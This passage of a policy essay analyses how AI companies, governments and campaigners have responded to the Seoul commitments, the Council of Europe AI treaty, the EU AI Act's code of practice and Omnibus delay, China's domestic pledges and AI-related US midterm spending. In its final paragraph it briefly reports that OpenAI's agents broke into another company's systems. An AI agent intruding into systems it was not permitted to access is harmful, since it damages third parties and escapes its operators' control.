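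The companies' endorsement also committed them to very little. The same month, the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic and OpenAI supported slowing down only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, all stopped at once on identical, verifiable terms. One refusal would prevent the deal, as with a treaty that every country must ratify, so each company can support the idea while expecting that it will probably never have to stop.

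The companies may have set these conditions in good faith. A developer that stopped alone would lose customers and might not make the world any safer, because its rivals could build the same model. If governments later proposed a pause that met those conditions, employees could quote the endorsement back at a company that refused.

Signing a letter that one's employer supports is also much safer than accusing that employer of skipping a test. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable but that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They found no clear whistleblowing channel at Zhipu (now Z.ai). Without better protection, few employees are likely to monitor their employers in the way Dai's theory assumes.

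A case in which staff cited the Seoul commitments to delay a release or demand more tests would be better evidence that the commitments had mobilised employees. Such arguments could happen entirely inside a company, so the public record may understate how often they occur. Researchers could ask former employees whether colleagues ever mentioned the commitments when deciding whether a model was ready.

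### Who does this work in China

Three Chinese companies joined the Seoul commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier company to sign initially, and 01.AI and MiniMax followed. None of the three had published a framework by the end of 2025, and Zhipu still had none in mid-2026. Five of the other 17 signatories had also failed to publish one, but the Chinese companies had the worst record.

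Chinese companies made more promises at home. In December 2024 seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed body. They promised to assess models before public release and to keep testing them afterwards, according to Zhang and colleagues. An updated version in July 2025 put more emphasis on misuse in high-risk fields and had five new signatories. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was not among the signatories this time. In February 2026 thirteen companies signed separate commitments on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

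The domestic commitments came after the Seoul commitments and overlap with them, so Seoul may have served as a model. But Chinese companies already had a stronger reason to test their products. Since August 2023, China's internet regulator has required security assessments before companies release certain generative AI services to the public. These assessments focus more on issues such as "core socialist values" and discrimination than on catastrophic risk. A company that carried them out would partly comply with the Seoul commitments, whether or not those commitments had influenced it.

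The state also does much of the monitoring. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has a central role in setting standards, testing models and organising companies' safety commitments, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by Beijing-based Concordia AI. In July 2025 CAICT released tests of 15 models from three companies. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of CAICT's reported results are anonymised, even where they identify high risks. Officials who know which model failed can put private pressure on its developer, but Chinese customers and journalists can't if the report doesn't name the model.

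Standards bodies can also turn expectations into requirements. In 2024 China's national standards committee TC260 published an AI safety governance framework, since revised, that covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. The framework is not binding, but the committee bases technical standards on it. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a proposal for eight new standards on AI agents. Zhang and colleagues do not report that the committee is acting on an international commitment, and its concerns overlap with those of regulators elsewhere, so the third test is hard to apply.

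Independent researchers come closer to the role that METR and the Midas Project play elsewhere. Concordia AI surveyed thirteen Chinese developers and found that only three had published the results of risk evaluations. It also runs a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models. In August 2026 its *AI Safety in China* reported that the platform's risk measures had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Officials and companies could act on such results, but it is unclear whether any company has changed a model in response.

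Chinese regulators can act quickly when they want to. After OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned enterprises, citing data security. They needed no protest or open letter to act, and in Zhang and colleagues' account no international commitment played a part. This suggests that Chinese ministries can substitute for campaigners, but that they choose which risks to address.

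An international commitment might influence that choice indirectly. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks the Chinese government backed a new national association for AI safety mainly to take part in global discussions. Officials with this aim have some reason to care whether foreigners believe Chinese companies' promises. But the evidence lacks a case in which a ministry told a company to publish a framework, or to test a model differently, because of what the company had signed at Seoul.

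The paper by Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at Chinese universities, is a modest example of pressure. It points out that the Chinese signatories broke their Seoul promise, and recommends that regulators require frontier developers to maintain safety frameworks. It therefore passes the first two tests. On the third, the Seoul commitments are only a small part of the argument. The paper relies more on Xi Jinping's call for early warning and emergency response on AI, and on China's existing emergency law, which are probably more persuasive to a Chinese official than a pledge three companies made at a foreign summit.

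## How industry has responded to AI rules in Europe and the United States

Companies that never published a safety framework have had no need to campaign against the Seoul commitments, because they can ignore them with almost no consequences. Industry has fought harder over rules that could bind it. Since 2023, AI companies, their investors and their trade associations have tried to influence a treaty, a European law and a growing number of American state laws. Only a response to an international commitment counts as counter-mobilisation, so it matters which rule prompted each campaign.

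| Episode | What set it off | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute over companies in the Council of Europe treaty, 2022–24 | Drafts of the treaty | International commitment |
| Lobbying over the EU's code of practice, 2024–25 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | Supranational law |
| Call for delay and the Omnibus, 2025–26 | The AI Act's approaching deadlines | Supranational law |
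| American election spending, 2025–26 | State AI laws, and Congress's failure to override them | State laws and federal bills |
| US rejection of global AI governance, from 2025 | Proposals by the UN and other bodies | Possible international commitments |

### Who wanted companies left out of the treaty

From the beginning, American negotiators wanted the Council of Europe's treaty to bind governments but not companies, according to Hoxtell (2025) in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*. They could accept rules for public bodies and companies working on their behalf, because Congress had already authorised such rules. Congress had not decided how to regulate other companies, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied mostly to federal agencies. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position, and so did Israel, according to Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at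 risk* (2023).

The United States was an observer with no vote, but it could refuse to sign. Early in the talks it asked for drafting sessions that only potential signatories could attend, and the Council of Europe agreed. By June 2023 the United States had proposed an "opt-in", under which the treaty would cover public bodies and each state could choose whether to extend it to companies. States usually have to declare their exemptions from a treaty, and Euractiv pointed out that an opt-in would spare governments the embarrassment of exempting their companies in public. An anonymous source told Euractiv that the Council's staff tolerated the idea partly because they hoped Washington would pay to promote the treaty.

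The EU wanted the opposite default, an "opt-out", under which the treaty would cover companies unless a state exempted them. The two sides reached a stalemate in late January 2024. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the United States and its allies threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies.

The EU could make concessions on the treaty because the AI Act would bind companies in Europe regardless of the treaty's terms. Hoxtell found that Germany, France and several other EU members cared more about attracting many signatories than about an ambitious text.

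On national security, the United States, not the EU, wanted the stricter treaty. It wanted the text to cover national security uses of AI, so that a government like China's could not join without accepting limits on them. The European Commission had no mandate to agree, and the final text exempts these uses. Washington was willing to restrict governments, including its own, in ways that the EU was not, so it was not simply seeking the weakest treaty it could get.

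### Whether companies lobbied or governments acted for them

For most of the negotiations, companies had little reason to lobby. Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Telefónica were among those that took part, but Hoxtell notes that private sector attendance dropped considerably after the Council released a working draft in July 2023. The International Chamber of Commerce (2023) welcomed the Council's efforts that September. American companies expected no new duties from the treaty, and European ones would have to follow the AI Act anyway. In Goldstein and Martin's terms, companies thought that *p*, the probability that the treaty threatened their interests, was close to zero.

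By January 2024 the EU's proposal had made this less certain. Three American trade groups, the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), Chamber of Progress and the Developers Alliance, wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken. SIIA's *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024) warned that mandatory commitments could constrain American lawmakers and derail the progress Biden had already made, and objected to giving the Council authority over private AI development. Despite its title, SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts* explains that the groups wanted Blinken to keep binding duties for companies out of the treaty. They were responding to a letter from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had asked him to oppose exempting companies.

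This letter is the clearest case of counter-mobilisation against an international AI commitment. The groups named the treaty, wrote while governments were negotiating it, and would have had nothing to write about without it. The letter also fits the contest model, in which opponents try harder once supporters start competing with them.

But the letter can't be why the United States wanted to exclude companies, because the government had taken that position at least a year earlier. At most, the letter made it harder for Blinken to compromise. American officials may have anticipated what companies wanted, or companies may have told them privately. The Council of Europe lists Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its partner companies, which suggests that they had access to the organisation but doesn't show what they asked for. AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of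 automated decisions, attributed the American position to a "well-known interest in not messing with the Silicon Valley". The suspicion is reasonable, but where the companies are based is weak evidence of what they did.

### What the treaty lets states choose

The final text is somewhat stronger than an opt-in, although Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in approach prevailed. Under Article 3, every party "shall address" the risks that private companies create, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to those companies or by "other appropriate measures". A state can decide how to address these risks, but it must do something, whereas the American proposal of June 2023 would have let it do nothing. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) describes Article 3 as the result of conflicting views and political pressures.

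Each state must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. By June 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed three declarations. Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to companies, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine chose other appropriate measures. The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan had signed without declaring a choice, so they would have to declare one if they ratified.

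A state can change its declaration at any time. Companies that lose the argument when their country ratifies could therefore try again under the next government, without having to persuade it to leave the treaty. Compliance groups could do the same in a country that started with the weaker option.

Another paragraph of Article 3 may matter more for frontier developers. It exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer that trained a dangerous model and kept it inside the company would mostly be outside the treaty, even in Norway.

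### How civil society answered

In the *Open Letter to Council of Europe Member States* (2024), AlgorithmWatch and more than 30 other organisations asked governments not to exempt companies. The signatories included digital rights groups, doctors' and lawyers' associations, and an alliance of investors. AlgorithmWatch says over 90 organisations supported a further letter. Simmons predicts that this kind of coalition will form around a treaty, but these groups wanted to strengthen a commitment that did not yet exist rather than make a government keep one.

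CADE's *Canadian civil society and experts rally against private sector carve-outs* describes a letter in which Canadian groups urged Ottawa to reject any exemption for companies. Ottawa was probably a better target than the Council, because Canadian politicians answer to Canadian voters. Canada signed the treaty in February 2025 but has not said which option it will take, so the groups can still campaign on it.

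Governments kept civil society and business out of the drafting group and classified its documents, so campaigners could not follow the drafting closely. The groups could comment on drafts but had little time, and they often had to repeat their comments in plenary meetings to make sure governments noticed them. According to Hoxtell, they still won some changes, including a duty in Article 16 to assess the impact of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

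Groups that wanted the Council of Europe's AI treaty to cover companies fully did not succeed, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) said it was disappointed with the text. The Council's parliamentary assembly, PACE, unanimously called the treatment of companies a "significant loophole" and urged member states to apply the treaty fully to companies when they ratified it. The assembly could only advise, but its members also sit in their national parliaments, where they may later vote on ratification.

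Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that the EU was still the only party to the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2026. The article discusses the legal scholar Mujib Jimoh's term for such a treaty, "expressive hard law". The convention is binding in form but for now works mainly as a signal, and governments gain some reputation by signing it without having to change their laws. Parliamentary approval takes time, and some governments may also be wary of the conference of parties that would start to interpret the treaty once it was in force. These factors could delay ratification without an industry campaign, and there is little sign of a campaign against it.

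### The EU's code of practice

Companies had much more to lose under the AI Act, which places duties on developers of general-purpose models, those that can perform many different tasks, and further duties on developers of the most advanced ones. A code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that refuse must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

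Independent experts drafted the code between late 2024 and July 2025, and companies lobbied throughout. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, concluded that large technology companies had pressed the Commission to weaken the code and had "enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process", according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. To show that companies' better access changed the code, researchers would need to compare successive drafts with the companies' requests and check whether other participants had requested the same changes.

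The Act, not the Seoul commitments, prompted this lobbying. But the code's safety and security chapter contains many of the same measures as those commitments, including risk assessments and published thresholds. This allows an unusual comparison, because the same companies had to decide whether to make similar promises again, this time with a regulator involved.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. All nine companies had signed the Seoul commitments. Meta was willing to make those safety commitments, which nobody could enforce, but rejected a code that a regulator would use to judge its compliance. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

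The decision by xAI complicates this. The company said that it supported the safety chapter but considered the copyright rules an overreach, and the Seoul commitments don't mention copyright. Someone who looked only at the list of full signatories would miss this distinction and conclude that xAI opposed European safety rules. If Brussels had asked companies to commit only to the safety rules, more of them might have agreed.

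The US government also objected. Vice President JD Vance warned at the Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. In April Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments to oppose the draft code. The Commission published a code anyway, and most of the large American developers signed it. The US government had taken a harder line than many of the companies it was defending, perhaps because companies that sell in Europe have to keep dealing with the regulator.

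### The call for delay and the Omnibus

In early July 2025, leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend the main parts of the AI Act for two years. Most of these companies are business users of AI and do not train frontier models. In Goldstein and Martin's terms, they had started to organise once the deadlines were close enough for them to see what the rules would cost. Mistral signed the code a few weeks later. Meckling would probably call this hedging, since the company tried to postpone the rules while preparing to comply with them.

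A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one for part of the Act. The proposal was in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws, and covered "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or assessing credit. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the final law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

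| Duties | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The Commission's main explanation was that technical standards were not ready. The Act requires a company's system to be accurate and robust, for example, and standards specify how to measure this. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies. The European standards bodies were supposed to finish them in 2025 but did not. Without them, a small company would have had to interpret the Act itself and might have paid for the wrong tests.

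The EU postponed the rules that depended on the missing standards, which supports this explanation. Developers of general-purpose models had a code of practice, so they did not need to wait for the standards. The EU let their duties begin on time in August 2025. If lobbying by the largest American companies had been decisive, we might have expected the EU to delay the duties they had lobbied over most.

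But the standards can't explain everything in the package. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* reports that campaigners objected to plans to reopen the AI Act and the EU's data protection and electronic privacy laws. The data protection and privacy laws were already in force and did not depend on AI standards. The campaigners called the plans an "unprecedented attack" on digital rights and alleged that the Commission had adopted the key messages of large technology companies. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE replied that its proposals clarified existing concepts without removing core safeguards.

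Similar wording is weak evidence of influence, since a company and an official may both notice that a deadline is impractical. Industry also helps write the standards, so it has some influence over how late they are, though this doesn't mean that any company deliberately delayed them. Most plausibly, the missing standards gave the Commission a good reason to delay the high-risk duties, and pressure from companies made it more willing to do so and to add other changes. The final law also banned AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent, so it wasn't simply a list of industry's requests.

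American pressure probably had a smaller role in the delay. In November 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel to changes in the EU's digital rules, but the Commission had published its proposal a few days earlier. European companies had also given the Commission a separate reason to act.

Ten weeks after promising in a declaration to apply the Council of Europe treaty through the AI Act, the EU used the Omnibus to postpone some of the parts of the Act that do most to protect people's rights. The treaty is not yet in force, so the EU has broken no promise to other parties. Campaigners who think the delay weakens the treaty's protection could quote the declaration, but their published objections concern European laws. The delay matters less for frontier safety because the Omnibus did not postpone the duties on the most advanced models.

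### The money in the American midterms

In the United States, industry concentrated on Congress and the states. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs and a non-profit, launched in August 2025. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state AI laws (federal pre-emption). Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna.

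A month before the launch, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote was a defeat for companies that wanted one national rule, and states were still passing laws. These events explain the timing of the launch much better than the Seoul commitments, which companies had signed more than a year earlier.

The network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, while its main committee's official filing showed $50.3 million, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The larger figure covers the whole network, including its non-profit arm, Build American AI, which can run advertisements about issues without naming its donors, so outsiders can't check the total.

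Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. It supports stronger safeguards and opposes federal pre-emption. Anthropic gave $20 million to its non-profit arm, Public First Action, in February 2026, and its donations had reached at least $40 million by October. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending the money on elections. This restriction may have less effect than it seems to, because the network could use Anthropic's gift for its other work and spend more of its remaining money on elections.

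Final spending by the industry and the safety movement was closer to even than might be expected. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates it backed | 48 | 17 |
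| Candidates elected | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |
| Race for New York's 12th District | $8 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Alex Bores |

Other totals measure different things. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker showing $79 million in AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations by AI developers and leading individuals to political groups linked to the industry, not the groups' own spending. Because that total includes Anthropic's donations, it doesn't measure opposition to regulation.

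The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections through its own political groups, some supporting Republicans and others Democrats. State legislators don't ratify treaties, so this spending seems unlikely to be a response to an international commitment.

### What the spending achieved

Alex Bores was a member of the New York State Assembly and a co-author of the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In the June 2026 Democratic primary for a seat in Congress, Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent nearly twice as much to support him, but he lost. In the simple lottery contest, that spending advantage would have given him about a 65% chance of winning if the two sides were otherwise equal. A single race can't refute the model, and voters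 in Manhattan had other reasons to choose between the candidates.

The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept one legislator who had written a state AI law out of Congress but did not fill the seat with an opponent of regulation. It may have cared more about warning other legislators. If so, the warning was not very effective, because two others who had written state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in November with help from Public First.

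NDTV Profit reports that the race also energised safety advocates, and that Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million after strong objections from OpenAI employees. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, later said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. Here the opponents of a rule provoked its supporters, the reverse of what happens in Chaudoin's model.

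After the primaries, both networks became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats and would have won anyway, so its record of 41 winners out of 48 is little evidence of its influence, just as high compliance with an easy treaty is little evidence that the treaty changed behaviour.

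Two groups linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. This was the network's largest outlay on a competitive general election. Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline", lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Two more Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Lori Buckhout in North Carolina, lost after the network had spent over $500,000 on their races, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

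AI money does not fully explain these defeats. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes a national swing that carried Democrats to victory in places they had rarely won. Stan notes that most Republicans supported by either AI network lost, which suggests that party mattered more than who paid for the advertisements.

Still, industry's money may have started to hurt the candidates who received it. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Many voters were also angry about data centres. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election, so it seems to have run short of useful places to spend money.

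Campaign spending also does not always win a politician's support. The network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, a main beneficiary of its spending, has called for federal guardrails.

Opponents of regulation can block a federal AI law without winning most elections. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that such a law needs 60 votes in the Senate. Forty-one senators can therefore stop one, and a single determined group may be able to extract concessions from a bill that most of Congress supports. This gives Public First the harder task when it wants a new federal law, but Leading the Future has the harder task on pre-emption, because it needs to pass a bill that Public First only has to block.

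### What this has to do with international promises

The two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, disagree mainly about whether Congress should override state laws. Leading the Future did not attack the Seoul commitments, and Public First did not need them to argue for the RAISE Act, so most of the spending fails the second test of attribution. Industry's silence about Seoul is weak evidence by itself, but the timing and targets of the spending also suggest that it was a response to state laws.

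The outcome could still affect whether companies keep their international promises. California's law on safety frameworks and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, are the main American laws that give the Seoul promise any legal force. If Congress overrode them without passing something similar, companies would again be free to ignore their frameworks, even if Congress had not intended to weaken the Seoul promise. A strict federal law would instead require companies to follow them. The phrase "national framework" covers both possibilities, so a politician's or company's support for one is weak evidence of whether they want the promises kept.

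The election may also affect future treaties. Senators who owe a favour to either network would vote on whether to ratify the Council of Europe treaty or any agreement with China. A donor concerned only with Californian law in 2026 could therefore influence a treaty vote in 2028.

### Brockman and the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Brockman, signed the White House Accord for the company. The companies agreed to outside audits and promised to ensure that their systems do not hack into others in unintended ways. Three weeks later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) that Leading the Future, a group to which Brockman and his wife had given $25 million, opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". The group was then spending millions on at least 48 congressional races.

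Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, another group that opposes Leading the Future, accused some industry leaders of paying "lip service to regulation" because they knew what the public wanted. OpenAI replied that the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity. Brockman's spokesperson declined to comment, but Brockman wrote in 2025 that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation". Hunt did not address the donation but said that the group was looking for candidates who would advance "a strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework".

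Brockman made the donation before the Accord, so it can't have been a response to it, and by the time he signed he had already backed out of giving more. Supporting both the Accord and Leading the Future is also consistent in principle, because the Accord is voluntary and national, while Leading the Future objects mainly to binding rules made by states. A company might sign such a pledge to avoid strict laws, since voluntary standards can reduce public demand for compulsory ones.

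OpenAI has also called for mandatory federal safety rules, a position that is harder to reconcile with the donation. Some candidates that Leading the Future supported, such as Julia Letlow in Louisiana, say they oppose "heavy-handed" regulation of AI. Whether the two conflict depends on what OpenAI does when Congress considers a specific bill. The criticism will look unfair if OpenAI supports compulsory audits that would cost it more than its rivals, but Blaettler will have been right if the company supports pre-emption and finds fault with every proposal for audits.

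### Washington's rejection of global AI governance

The Trump administration has opposed international AI rules more openly than Biden's did. In February 2025 the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. That July the administration used its AI Action Plan to criticise international bodies for promoting burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct. In September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

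This changed US policy on private companies less than it seems, because Biden's negotiators had also refused to accept an international duty to regulate American AI companies. Biden did want a treaty on how governments use AI, and he signed one. Trump has not withdrawn that signature, but Hoxtell thinks the Trump administration is highly unlikely to seek ratification.

There is some evidence that industry wanted Washington to resist foreign rules. The most direct is the trade groups' letter to Blinken, because it concerned an international AI commitment. However, the groups sent it to the Biden administration, not to Trump's. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he would work with Trump to push back against governments that were going after American companies, but he was talking mostly about censorship and European rules for online platforms. Campaign Legal Center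 describes large donations by AI companies and their leaders to Trump's inauguration. The donations may have bought access, but they don't show that anyone used it to argue against global governance.

Some industry influence would leave no record of lobbying. Trump's first adviser on AI, David Sacks, was a venture capitalist who already shared much of the industry's view of regulation, so nobody would have needed to persuade him that international rules were a bad idea.

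The Trump administration probably would have rejected global governance of AI even without encouragement from AI companies. On his first day back in office, Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, neither of which threatened those companies. The same distrust of international bodies would lead him to oppose a UN role in AI. Officials also feared that global rules would slow the United States in its competition with China. AI companies have encouraged that argument, but it didn't originate with them.

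By the autumn of 2026 the US government had agreed to a standing AI dialogue with China but still rejected a global authority. Two months earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed an international effort to manage the pace of AI, which may have made the dialogue easier for Trump to accept. But OpenAI's agents had also broken into another company's systems that July, and learning of this would have given Trump his own reasons to want a way to warn Beijing about future incidents.
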